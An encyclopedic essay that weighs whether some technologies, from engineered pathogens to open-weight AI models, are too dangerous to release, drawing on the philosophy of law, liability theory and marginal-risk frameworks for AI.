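# Whether some technologies are too dangerous to release, however responsibly most people would use them

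## What it means to condemn a technology

Most tools that can hurt people are sold openly, and societies deal with misuse by punishing the misusers. Many people think a few technologies call for stricter treatment, and that no private person should have a nuclear warhead or an engineered plague, even someone who would never harm anyone with it. The basis and scope of this exception are questions for ethics and the philosophy of law. They have come up over weapons, biological research and cryptography, and since 2019 over AI models. Some writers hold that only the misuser is ever at fault. Others would weigh each technology's likely harms against its benefits, and still others think this weighing should stop past some level of destructive power.

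If a man stabs his neighbour with a kitchen knife, the police arrest him and shops go on selling knives. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) asked what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s had found a way to make one from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In that world, prosecuting the bombers seems unlikely to be enough.

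The reason has to do with what punishment can achieve, not with guilt, since the bomber and the stabber are both murderers. Punishment comes after the harm, and it prevents further harm only by deterring people or locking them up. A society can survive the stabbings that deterrence fails to stop, and go on enforcing its laws. But each failure to stop a bomber could destroy a city, and Bostrom expects that deterrence would fail with some nihilists, extortionists, and people who are merely curious.

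### A use, a user, a release and the technology itself

People who call a technology dangerous may be judging a use, a user, a release or the technology itself. Take a DNA synthesis machine, which builds stretches of DNA to order. If someone makes a lethal virus with it, one can condemn that use and still think well of the machine. A supplier who turns away a buyer with a history of threats is judging a user, even though the buyer hasn't misused a machine. One can condemn a release, such as a company's decision to sell the machines to anybody with the money. Condemning the technology itself means judging that nobody should make, hold or release it.

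Bostrom's proposal for DNA synthesis shows that one can object to one form of release and still keep the technology in use. He proposes that a small number of closely monitored providers do the synthesis for customers, instead of letting anyone buy a machine.

The four judgements also differ in how much they restrict honest users. Condemning a use doesn't restrict them at all, restricting a release limits their access, and condemning the technology denies it to everyone, even the most careful laboratory. Condemning a technology therefore needs the strongest argument, and many people who call one "too dangerous" mean only that it is too dangerous to release.

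### Forms of release

A capability is what a technology lets its holder do, whatever the holder intends. Releasing a capability means making it available to people the releaser does not choose individually. There are several ways to do this, and they differ most in how far the releaser can reverse the decision.

Publishing a design is permanent. As Bostrom puts it, "We can invent but we cannot un-invent." Keeping a design secret is also difficult. In Bostrom's story, the physicist Leo Szilard, who discovers the easy bomb, cannot persuade his colleagues to keep quiet without explaining the danger, which would spread the idea. A company that sells devices has a little more control. It can stop selling, and the authorities can try to collect the devices already in circulation, though some owners will hide theirs. A company that keeps the machine and sells only a supervised service has much more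 control, because it can check each order, refuse a customer or close down, though its customers still keep whatever they have already received.

AI developers face the same choice. Many run their models on their own computers and let the public send in requests. Others make their models open-weight, which means they post the weights, the trained parameters that make a model work, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls this kind of release "one-directional". A developer that keeps its model closed can still release the weights later, but it cannot take them back. While it hosts the model, it can limit access, watch for abuse and withdraw a version that turns out badly, but it can do none of this once the weights are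 public. Users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards and pass the altered copy to many others, and a repaired version helps only those who choose to install it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that the risks spread across borders and concludes that every country has an interest in managing them.

A technology can be released permanently without everyone being able to use it. Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open-weight models take a lot of computing power and skill to run and retrain, so the main danger is misuse by well-resourced groups. The benefits of release are permanent too. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines to keep patient records in the building can go on using it whatever the developer later decides.

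Permanence matters most because of its effect on timing. The operator of a service can release a capability, see what people do with it and make corrections, but someone who posts a design or a set of weights has to be right beforehand, when there is the least evidence about how people will behave.

### Ordinary reasoning about misuse

In ordinary cases people draw on three ideas, usually without separating them. One is the harm principle, which John Stuart Mill set out in *On Liberty* in 1859. Mill held that society may use power over a person against that person's will only "to prevent harm to others", and that the person's own good is not enough to justify it. *The Limits of Law*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example that the state may stop a man from beating up someone else but not from smashing his own property. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg later defended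 a milder version, in which preventing harm to others is always a good reason for a criminal law, but preventing serious offence can be one too. Under either version, the law seems at first sight to have no grounds for acting against a person who keeps a dangerous object and hurts nobody.

Another idea is expected harm, which is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose that a million people own knives and that one owner in 100,000 will kill somebody. The expected harm is ten deaths. Now suppose that a million people own a device that could kill ten million, and that only one owner in ten million would use it that way. There is about a one-in-ten chance that anyone misuses the device, so the expected harm is a million deaths. That is 100,000 times the expected harm from the knives, even though each owner of the device is a hundred times less likely to misuse it.

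Expected harm alone does not condemn anything, because people accept a good deal of it in exchange for benefits. Duff and Marshall (2015), in *'Abstract Endangerment', Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, give driving as an example. Societies let amateurs drive fast enough to cause serious injury in a collision, in cars that could be safer, because they value what driving brings.

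The remaining idea is intervening agency, which bears on who answers for the harm when a second person's free choice comes between the first person's act and the harm. *Accountability and Intervening Agency* (Bazargan-Forward 2016) gives the case of a builder who carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, so that a vandal takes it for a ride and wrecks some property. The damage would not have happened without the builder's act, which made it much more likely, and the builder could have known both things. Yet most of the blame seems to belong to the vandal. The legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré turned this reaction into a rule of criminal law, under which the free, deliberate and informed act of a second person normally relieves the first of responsibility, unless the two are acting together. The House of Lords endorsed the rule in *Kennedy (No 2)*, where a drug user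 had injected himself without pressure from the defendant.

The philosopher Alan Gewirth gave the rule a moral form in 1981. Pomona College's *Gewirth on Absolute Rights* (2022) describes his example, in which terrorists threaten to blow up a city unless a man named Abrams tortures his mother to death. Gewirth argued that Abrams must refuse, and that if the terrorists then blow up the city, they alone are responsible, because their knowing act comes between his refusal and the deaths. But these terrorists already have their bomb, whereas a person who releases a dangerous capability supplies the means to do harm. Extending Gewirth's verdict to that person therefore requires a further argument.

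### Why the principle is hard to ground

Philosophers who share the intuition have had trouble saying what supports it. Bazargan-Forward quotes the criminal lawyer Sanford Kadish, who found its origin "a bit mysterious", and the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who called it "an intuition in search of a foundation".

The vandal's conduct may seem worse than the builder's because it carries a greater risk of harm. If leaving the keys raises the chance of a theft by 10 per cent, and a theft raises the chance of damage by 50 per cent, then the builder has added a 5 per cent risk and the vandal a 50 per cent risk. Bazargan-Forward accepts that this is part of the explanation, but describes a case in which the first person runs the greater risk. That person's act is 95 per cent likely to prompt a very dangerous individual, whose own act would be 95 per cent likely to do harm, so the combined risk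 is just over 90 per cent. Somebody else takes the opportunity instead, and does the harm by an act that had only a 5 per cent chance of causing it. Differences in risk therefore cannot explain why the second person's conduct seems worse in this case. The explanation is weaker still for a release to millions, because each recipient is unlikely to misuse the capability, but it may be close to certain that some recipient will.

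A different defence is that an act governed by one person's will cannot also be another person's doing. Du Bois-Pedain (2021), in *Novus Actus and Beyond*, argues that the courts do not decide cases this way. They have held a suspect responsible for the death of a person he used as a human shield, although a police officer fired the shot and was at fault in civil law for doing so. They have also held an attacker responsible when the victim, after consideration, refused a blood transfusion on religious grounds and died. Du Bois-Pedain prefers a test from Feinberg, in which the more expectable the second act was, the less likely it is to break the connection between the first act and the harm. Feinberg had a particular second person in mind. In a wide release, misuse by somebody may be highly expectable while misuse by any named recipient is not, and the test does not establish which should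 count.

Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, rejects the moral version of the principle outright. He compares two ways in which a man called Stringer might bring about an enemy's death. In one, Stringer shoots him. In the other, Stringer truthfully tells a vengeful acquaintance that the enemy murdered someone he loved, and the acquaintance freely decides to kill the enemy. In both cases, Stringer intends the death and expects it with a probability of 0.8. Blomberg concludes that Stringer is equally to blame in both. The killer's guilt does not reduce Stringer's, because there is no fixed amount of blame to divide between them. Blomberg allows that the legal rule may still be good policy, since courts can seldom be sure what a defendant foresaw.

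This argument is strongest against people who want the harm, and hardly any inventor or company does. For those who are only reckless or negligent, Blomberg makes the weaker claim that they can bear some blame, but not full blame. Bazargan-Forward reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks the vandal acts worse than the builder, because the vandal also wrongs the builder by making him answerable for the damage, but the builder may still owe compensation. On either account, people who release a technology can bear some responsibility for harm caused by those who misuse it.

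### Two harm principles

Even a complete account of blame would not settle what anyone should prevent. Duff and Marshall argue that Mill and many of his successors conflated two principles. The Harmful Conduct Principle is that there is good reason to criminalise a type of conduct if it wrongfully causes harm to others or creates a danger of it. The Harm Prevention Principle is that there is good reason to restrict a type of conduct if doing so will efficiently prevent harm, whether or not the conduct is harmful in itself.

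Drink-driving laws illustrate the difference. A law against driving while unfit through drink fits the Harmful Conduct Principle well. Many countries also forbid driving with more than a fixed amount of alcohol in the blood, but some drivers can exceed that limit safely, and a few know they can, perhaps because they have taken tests. Such a driver endangers nobody, so the Harmful Conduct Principle gives no reason to convict her. The Harm Prevention Principle does give one, if a fixed limit saves lives more efficiently than proving each driver's unfitness in court.

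Duff and Marshall argue against exempting a driver who can safely exceed the limit, though this may seem unfair to her. An exemption would encourage overconfident drivers, who are just the people the limit is for. Special tests could identify the safe drivers, but somebody would have to pay for them, and a safe driver who skipped the test would still be breaking a rule without endangering anyone. The state must therefore tell her that she has to obey so that it can enforce the limit on others. Duff and Marshall think she can reasonably accept this if the burden is not too heavy. Once the rule is legitimately in force, she has a civic duty to keep it, and her offence is breaching that duty. They treat gun licences the same way, since an unlicensed owner may be as safe as a licensed one.

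Anyone who wants to withhold a technology however individuals would use it needs the Harm Prevention Principle, which allows restrictions on harmless conduct when they prevent harm. A person who would use the technology well does nothing harmful, so her own conduct can't justify keeping it from her. Under this principle, it also matters less that someone else's choice comes between the technology's release and the harm, because a legislature can make a preventive rule without accusing the people who must follow it of wrongdoing.

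A rule justified by prevention loses its justification if it does not prevent the harm, so those who would withhold a technology must show that withholding it works. The burden the rule imposes must also be reasonable. Duff and Marshall's examples are mostly light burdens, such as a slower journey or a driving test, but losing a medical or scientific tool could be far heavier. They claim only that there is a good reason for such rules, which other reasons may outweigh. Their argument is also about the state. A company that declines to publish its own design coerces nobody, so it needs less justification than a government that forbids everyone to have one.

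### Three senses of "threshold"

Calling a technology "too dangerous" implies a threshold, but people who use the phrase have different thresholds in mind. An arithmetical threshold is the point at which there are enough holders, and enough harm per misuse, to make catastrophe likely. Crossing it involves larger numbers but no new moral principle. Suppose that each holder of a city-destroying weapon has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year, independently of the others. With a thousand holders, the yearly chance of an attack is about 0.1 per cent. With ten million, it is over 99.9 per cent. Bostrom notes that the more destructive a single misuse is, the harder it can be to carry out and still endanger the world.

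A moral threshold is the point at which a different moral principle applies and benefits no longer offset the risk. Someone might accept a small chance that a dam will burst and drown a village in return for enough electricity, but refuse the same chance of human extinction for any amount. Gewirth's absolute right is a related idea, although the limit he sets depends on the kind of act rather than the amount of harm.

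A policy threshold, such as the drink-driving limit, is a line fixed in advance and applied without reopening the argument in each case. For open-weight models, Tse and colleagues propose "red lines" that mark unacceptable outcomes in areas such as cyberattack and biological weapons, and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings and call for stricter precautions. They recommend that developers act on these warnings sooner when the weights will be public, because most controls are lost after release.

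A policy threshold can make sense without a moral threshold behind it. A legal alcohol limit for drivers may be a good law even though few people think driving becomes a different kind of wrong at that exact amount. Proof that danger comes only in degrees would count against a moral threshold, but it would do little to weaken the case for a fixed rule.

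## The view that only users can be blamed

Some people would reject any threshold of danger because they think a person can deserve blame for what he does with a gun or a virus, but the technology itself can't. The slogan "guns don't kill people, people kill people" is the popular version of this view. Many engineers hold it, though most philosophers of technology do not.

The view that only users can be blamed has good arguments in its favour. People can use the same object for opposite ends, or for something far from its original purpose. *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels, 2023) quotes the mathematician Hannah Fry's example of GPS, which began as a way to launch nuclear missiles and now helps people deliver pizzas. Blame also seems to require the ability to choose differently, which objects lack. A practical worry is that blaming the gun would give a killer an excuse.

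### Pitt's value-neutrality thesis

The philosopher Joseph Pitt gave the view its fullest defence in 2014. His value-neutrality thesis is that technological artefacts "do not have, have embedded in them, or contain values". An artefact here is a material object that people design to do something, such as a bridge, not a whole system such as a bureaucracy.

Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs Pitt's argument as follows. If artefacts contained values in any interesting sense, people could find them there by observation. People can't, so artefacts contain values only in a trivial sense or not at all.

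Pitt's main example is a set of low bridges over the parkways of Long Island. The political theorist Langdon Winner had argued that the planner Robert Moses made them low to keep out buses, and so keep out Black New Yorkers who relied on public transport to reach the beaches. Historians dispute the story, but both sides use it as an illustration. Pitt imagines searching the blueprint for Moses's racism. He finds numbers for the height of the bridge and the depth of the roadbed, and sees no principled way to call the first a human value and the second a mere measurement. The bridge is brick and stone, and Pitt asks what colour a value in it would be, or how much it would weigh. He adds that if a manufacturer had responded by selling lower buses, the same bridges would not have kept anyone out.

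Pitt takes a value to be a person's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates that person to act. Different people can bring different values to the same object. A university president may see the football stadium as a source of prestige, while a player sees it as a route to a professional career. Pitt grants that engineers make value judgements, such as how much safety to trade for money when they choose a cheaper way to cast a concrete ceiling. But he thinks it trivial to say that technology is full of values, because every decision involves such judgements.

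### Two replies to Pitt

Miller answers that people can find values in an artefact by asking why it has its features. Some city benches have high bars between the seats, which stop homeless people from lying down. Miller proposes that an artefact embodies a value if its function is value-laden, it needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and those features have no other reasonable justification.

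He also denies that this is trivial, because artefacts last and constrain later people who would never have made the same decisions. Moses designed his bridges when racial segregation was common in the United States, and they went on blocking buses long after public opinion had turned against segregation. Making the New York subway fully accessible to disabled people would now require digging up much of it again.

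Heyndels agrees that Pitt is wrong but thinks Miller has failed to show why. One of Miller's examples is a road sign warning of danger, whose shape and reflective surface help to keep drivers safe. Heyndels replies that Pitt could accept this and still insist that the metal is neutral, whatever message it carries. Heyndels thinks the deeper mistake is to treat an artefact as a lump of matter. A physicist can give the mass and shape of a hammer, but these alone don't show whether it is a good hammer or a faulty one. That also depends on what hammers are for, and so on what people intended when they made and used them.

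Historians and sociologists discover functions and intentions from ordinary evidence, so on this account values can be observed. Heyndels concludes that an artefact embodies a bad value if its makers intended it for a bad function and most people use it that way, as with the gas chambers of the Holocaust. Unintended harm can count as well. In 2009, two users showed that an HP camera could follow a white woman's face but not a black man's.

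This is the better reply, because it removes the assumption that made Pitt's search of the blueprint look hopeless. Pitt held that no artefact could embody a value, so a single counterexample is enough to refute him. But it doesn't show that every artefact embodies one, and Heyndels allows that many others may be neutral.

### What neutrality leaves open

Neither reply covers the technologies that cause most of the worry. The makers of a DNA synthesis machine intend it for research and medicine, and nearly all its users use it that way. By Heyndels's test, it embodies good values, if any. By Miller's principle, it embodies no bad ones either, since every feature has a reasonable justification unrelated to killing. The danger comes from a rare user, but both tests depend mainly on the designers and on typical use.

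Heyndels's allowance for unintended harm doesn't fill the gap on its own. The machine could contribute to a massacre against its makers' wishes, but Heyndels concedes that in this sense almost everything contributes to almost everything else, and that a water bottle on a desk contributes to the global economy. One would need a further reason to hold the contribution against the machine, such as the size of the massacre. Miller's point about durability applies to published designs too, but it doesn't show which releases are mistakes.

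Miller reaches a verdict on what people may build by considering the furnaces in the Nazi death camps, which had extra chambers to burn bodies faster and did not keep the ashes of different people apart. If such things are evil in themselves, he argues, nobody should build them even in an emergency, and he tests this with an imaginary plague of flesh-eating zombies. People condemn slavery without first subtracting its economic benefits, but if the furnaces are neutral, an engineer would have to weigh their good uses against their bad ones, and with some ingenuity one can think of a good use for anything.

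This argument might cover a weapon fit only for mass murder. But Miller assumes too quickly that a neutral object must have good uses. An object could contain no values and still have only bad uses, and an engineer who foresaw them would have ample reason to refuse to work on it.

The neutrality thesis also does little to excuse people who release things. Pitt's thesis is about objects, and handing something over is an act. A loaded gun may be as neutral as a hammer, but it is wrong to hand one to a man in a rage. *On Guns and other Devices* contrasts the gun slogan with the idea that the free circulation of guns changes a society. That circulation depends on people who made or sold the guns and people who decided to allow it. Excusing them requires an appeal to intervening agency, a separate principle with its own problems.

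Heyndels rejects neutrality but still holds that human beings are the proper targets of blame, including designers who should have known what harm their products would do. Miller points out that arms dealers have used neutrality to disclaim responsibility, and that Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, presented himself at Nuremberg as concerned only with technical matters.

### The argument from fairness

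A better defence of the careful user doesn't depend on technology being neutral. Even if some artefacts embody bad values, it seems unfair to take something away from a million people because one of them might abuse it. The others have done nothing wrong, and restricting them means treating them as suspects.

The English criminal lawyer Andrew Ashworth has developed this objection for what he calls risk-based possession offences. His example in *Reassessing Actus Reus* (2023) is having a knife in a public place, where the harm the law is meant to prevent goes well beyond the offence itself. Baker observes that guns cause harm only if the owner or someone else makes an independent choice to misuse them. The prosecutor does not have to prove that the owner meant to hurt anyone. In England, the owner of a prohibited gun can be guilty even if he sincerely believes it is an antique.

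Ashworth (2017), in *The Diffusion of Criminal Responsibility*, compares risk-based possession offences with three basic principles of the common law: the rule about intervening agency, the principle that people answer for what they do and not for what they fail to stop others from doing, and the principle that a conviction should require fault. He finds that many of these offences satisfy none of the three, though he doesn't claim that the principles are beyond criticism or that legislatures always follow them.

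Baker (2007), in *The Moral Limits of Criminalizing Remote Harms*, makes a similar complaint about laws against begging. Some officials defend these laws by arguing that beggars signal to criminals that nobody polices the area. Baker replies that this punishes beggars for an accidental effect of their conduct on strangers, and that a person should answer for another's crime only if she is "normatively involved" in it, not merely because she made it more likely.

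Ashworth accepts two kinds of possession offence as fair. One requires proof of a further intent, as when someone keeps explosives in order to bomb a station. The other punishes people who fail to safeguard a dangerous object. The second seems reasonable in a case like *R v Nathan Lee Munson* (2008), summarised by the LCCSA, a London solicitors' association. Munson had come by a sawn-off shotgun and ammunition innocently, but instead of handing them in to the police, he left them where there was a serious risk that they would fall into the wrong hands. The Court of Appeal upheld the mandatory minimum of five years in prison. The prosecutor did not have to prove carelessness, because the offence was possession, but the sentence would look much harsher if Munson had not been careless.

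If the safeguarding exception requires the holder of a dangerous object to keep it from people who would misuse it, then a laboratory with the recipe for a dangerous virus seems to have a similar duty, and it can't fulfil that duty while publishing the recipe. This extends Ashworth's view slightly, since he has objects such as guns in mind. Fairness is therefore a stronger defence for careful recipients of a technology than for whoever releases it.

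Ashworth's later work on omissions supports the extension. He thinks the law may fairly require banking professionals to report suspected money laundering, because they are best placed to notice it and they profit from the business. He would want any such duty to be clear and one that people are able to perform. A company that sells synthetic DNA is in much the same position as a bank.

Ashworth also objects mainly to convicting people, and refusing to sell something dangerous, such as plutonium, doesn't convict anyone. Even a general ban need not imply that any particular person is dangerous, as Duff and Marshall argued about the alcohol limit. Fairness is still a strong reason against broad restrictions, since honest users lose something because of what other people might do, but it doesn't rule them out.

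### Offenders who cannot be deterred

If society may not restrict careful users beforehand, it has to rely on punishment and compensation afterwards. *'Hard AI Crime'* (2024) traces the economic theory of crime from Jeremy Bentham to the economist Gary Becker. In this theory, the threat of punishment makes a would-be offender take account of the harm he would do to others. This assumes that he cares about the penalty and expects to be alive to suffer it.

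*Overstatements and Understatements in the Debate on Synthetic Biology, Bioterrorism and Ethics* (2021) notes that the danger of catching the disease they spread may not deter terrorists who are willing to die. A prison sentence is unlikely to deter them either. Penalties also have a maximum, so someone who already faces life imprisonment for killing ten people faces no greater penalty for killing ten million.

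Governments usually have more to lose, but they too are deterred only if they expect consequences. *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* (2023) reports that there is no defined international mechanism for holding a state to account if it develops or uses biological weapons. Chemical weapons have a treaty organisation with inspectors, but its joint inquiry with the United Nations into attacks in Syria lapsed when Russia blocked the renewal of the inquiry's mandate.

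### Damages that nobody can pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) uses a model of accidents to analyse a similar limit on liability. A "judgment proof" party can't pay in full for the harm it has caused. Suppose an experiment has a probability *p* of causing harm *h*, and the laboratory has assets *y*. The experiment is worthwhile for society only if its benefit exceeds *p* × *h*. But the laboratory can't lose more than it owns, so if *h* is larger than *y*, it compares the benefit with *p* × *y*.

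An organization's expected liability can be far smaller than the expected harm from its activities. Suppose a laboratory with $10 million in assets is considering an experiment with a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $10 billion of damage. The expected harm is $10 million, but the laboratory's expected liability is only $10,000. If it stands to gain $1 million, it will go ahead. It will also refuse to spend $100,000 on a precaution that halves the risk, because the precaution saves the public $5 million on average but the laboratory only $5,000. In general, Shavell (2005) writes, people in this position engage in the harmful activity too often and have too little incentive to take care.

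Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish this from cases where nobody can find the culprit. The two problems compound each other. If investigators had only a 50% chance of tracing an outbreak to the laboratory, the laboratory's expected liability would fall to $5,000.

One response is to sue a supplier who can pay. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (2026) describes how a gene-synthesis company might be liable for a bioterrorist attack if it failed to take a reasonable precaution, such as rejecting an order whose only contact was a post office box. The paper treats such liability as a complement to rules that apply before any harm occurs. Holding the company liable departs from the view that only users are to blame, since the company would be answering for its own part in a customer's crime.

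Compulsory insurance is a more promising fix. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (2017) proposes that laboratories doing dangerous experiments buy insurance against claims from accidents. A laboratory would then pay for the risk before anything went wrong, and victims would not depend on its wealth for compensation. But a large enough pandemic would bankrupt the insurer too. Money also cannot compensate the dead, and if a disaster killed most of a population, there might be no courts left to award damages and few survivors to claim them. Even for smaller disasters, the insurer would have to estimate how likely and how costly the harm was before setting a premium, and the paper acknowledges that these risks are often very uncertain. The insurer would also be judging the research itself before anyone had misused it.

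## The view that each technology should be weighed by its expected harm

Some people would judge every technology much as an insurer judges a dangerous experiment, by estimating the harm before any occurs. They think danger comes in degrees, and that one method works at every degree: estimating the harms and benefits, comparing the alternatives, and restricting the technology in proportion to the risk.

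This view can support outright bans. A private nuclear warhead would do its owner little good and could kill a million people, so its expected harm justifies a ban without any special rule for terrible weapons. But the ban, like a speed limit, depends on the balance of harms and benefits. If somebody found a use for private warheads that saved more lives than it endangered, anyone applying this view consistently would have to reconsider the ban.

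### Sandberg's two criteria

Anders Sandberg, who studies threats to humanity's survival, gives a version of this view in his essay *Objectively evil technology*. He was responding to a popular article that listed ten technologies nobody should ever build, including weaponised germs and machines that can suffer. Sandberg proposes calling a technology objectively evil if it predictably causes, without commensurate benefits, either a substantial increase in existential risk or a significant increase in death, suffering or other bad outcomes. Existential risk is the risk that humanity will die out or permanently lose its chance of a good future.

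Both criteria are comparative, despite the word "evil". Sandberg gives the example of a global surveillance state, which might protect people from engineered diseases but make a lasting tyranny more likely. A technology that raises one existential risk could be acceptable if it lowers others by more. It could also become acceptable if its holders prove reliable enough or somebody develops a safeguard. The word "predictably" excludes technologies whose dangers nobody could foresee. Sandberg doesn't think it immoral to develop these, though he expects developers to think carefully about how people might use their work.

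These criteria can be applied to the DNA synthesis machine, which passed Miller's and Heyndels's tests. Under them, the decision to sell the machines depends on how many deaths the sales will predictably cause, how much good the machines will do, and whether a supervised service could do the same good at less risk.

Sandberg admits that "commensurate" and "significantly" are weasel words. He asks whether halving the risk of nuclear and biological war would justify doubling the risk from superintelligent AI. He also asks whether interesting findings in physics, which humanity would keep for ever, could justify an experiment with a tiny chance of ending the world. He leaves both questions open, though he notes that on one principle benefits would count for little or nothing against existential risk. His criteria require people to compare harms with benefits, but he doesn't specify how much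 benefit would justify a given harm.

To test "significantly", Sandberg compares landmines with cars. By the figures he cites, landmines kill 15,000 to 20,000 people a year and road traffic kills about 1.2 million. Yet he thinks one can make the case against landmines, while the benefits of cars may outweigh the deaths. Judging a technology therefore requires an estimate of its benefits as well as the deaths it causes.

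Many people would say the difference is that landmines are meant to hurt people and cars are not. Sandberg decides against adding intention to his second criterion because it would excuse designers who meant well. The doctor who gave the guillotine its name believed it would reduce suffering, and Richard Gatling said he had invented his rapid-firing gun to make armies smaller and show that war was futile. Sandberg still thinks intention is a useful rule of thumb, since a society doesn't want its inventors working on better ways to harm people.

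He is right to leave intention out of a test for restricting technologies. Gatling's hopes may reduce the blame he deserves, but they don't affect how many people his gun will kill.

### Guns among other dangerous objects

A maker's purpose can still be evidence of danger. One approach to gun control starts by placing guns on a scale of dangerous objects, with a butter knife near one end and a nuclear weapon near the other. Nobody needs a statistical study to place the nuclear weapon there, because its designers built it to destroy cities. Cars, alcohol and cigarettes also kill many people, but their makers don't want them to, and engineers keep making cars safer.

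Guns, like nuclear weapons, are designed to injure and kill. But a gun can do far less damage, and people also use guns for hunting and sport. This approach therefore treats guns as suspect from the start, and bases how strictly to control them on evidence about the crimes and accidents they cause and the crimes they prevent.

The scale combines a ranking by design with a ranking by deaths, and the two can differ. A landmine is worse than a car by design, but cars cause more deaths. Someone who weighs expected harm should use design only as a first guess and abandon it when there is better evidence.

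Control can also come in degrees. A government can let a builder buy dynamite to blast a road, refuse it to someone who just enjoys explosions, and make every owner pay for any damage it causes, even if the owner was careful. It could treat gun owners similarly and require them to carry insurance.

What this approach weighs is the policy of letting millions of people buy guns, not the danger from any single owner.

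### Marginal risk

The expected harm of rare catastrophes is hard to estimate because there are few numbers to work from. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to decisions where uncertainty is high and many harms are hard to quantify. It is often easier to assess a technology's marginal risk, which is how much it adds to existing dangers. This idea has become central to arguments about open-weight AI models.

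Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for estimating the harm that open models add. One of their examples is fake sexual images of real people. The first step is to identify the threat and who is behind it, in this case individuals or online groups who target acquaintances and public figures. The second is to ask how bad the problem would be without open models. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of them. The third is to list existing defences, such as social media platforms removing the images.

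The fourth step is to look for evidence that open models make things worse, and Kapoor and colleagues found plenty. Users could adapt a model to depict a particular person, other people could then use the adapted version without much skill, and there had been real victims. The fifth step is to ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. This looked hard because many of the models could run on a phone or a laptop, although hosting sites could remove versions made for the purpose. The last step is to state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was considerable.

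They reached the opposite conclusion about using open models to find flaws in software. Attackers already had automated tools for this, there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models, and defenders could use the same models to find and repair the flaws. But they were judging the much weaker models of early 2024, and they assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools.

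The evidence on biology has changed since 2024, when Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for a biological attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

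Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. The dangers could still have been real, but those six had not shown that open models increased them. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no method for trading marginal risks against marginal benefits and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

### Choosing a baseline

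A technology's marginal risk can vary greatly depending on the baseline it is measured against. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the tests OpenAI ran before it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. On a test of practical knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological weapons, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, and the best models on the test came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

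gpt-oss-120b, then, added little compared with the other open models, but it offered anyone who downloaded it something close to expert performance, at least on that test, compared with a world without AI. Both comparisons are accurate, but the first supports release much more strongly.

Tse and colleagues compare each open-weight release with the best closed models. They recommend the most intensive testing and monitoring for a release that would surpass those models, standard checks for one that would match them, and lighter checks for one well below them. This focuses effort on the releases that would make the most difference. But the best closed models keep improving, so a model that would need intensive testing if released this year might need only light checks if released a few years later with the same capabilities. The later release may add less risk, but only because the world has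 already become more dangerous.

The estimates are also weak in practice. Tse and colleagues observe that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the added risk of open-weight models over closed ones as still unclear.

### How small risks add up

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that small increases accumulate. Bengio and colleagues warn that successive releases can produce a large total risk even if the risk from each one seems acceptable.

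Suppose that the chance of a catastrophic attack is 0.1 per cent a year, and that developers release any model that adds no more than 0.1 percentage points to it. If each model adds the full 0.1 points, the first release raises the yearly chance to 0.2 per cent and the twentieth raises it to 2.1 per cent. Every model passes the test, but together the twenty releases raise the chance of at least one attack in a decade from about 1 per cent to about 19 per cent.

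The test fails because each developer treats the risk from earlier releases as part of the background. The best reply is to measure every release against the same baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It recommends that developers state which they use. In the example, the tenth release adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk just before it. The total increase from the original 0.1 per cent is a full percentage point, which is much harder to dismiss.

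A cumulative budget goes further and limits the total risk. If the yearly chance of an attack may not exceed 1 per cent, the first nine releases use up the allowance and the tenth has to wait until better defences bring the risk down. Other industries have absolute limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites an American aviation standard that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable.

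A budget is compatible with weighing expected harm. Officials could set the budget by comparing the benefits and harms of the whole series of releases, just as they would weigh a gun policy without judging each sale. The budget would then work as a policy threshold.

But such a budget would be difficult to run. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that total risk is hard to quantify when catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence about them. This was a large part of the reason for using marginal risk. Somebody would also have to track how much of the budget all developers had used and decide whose releases came first. If releases exceeded the budget, bringing risk back within it could take years, because nobody can recall published weights.

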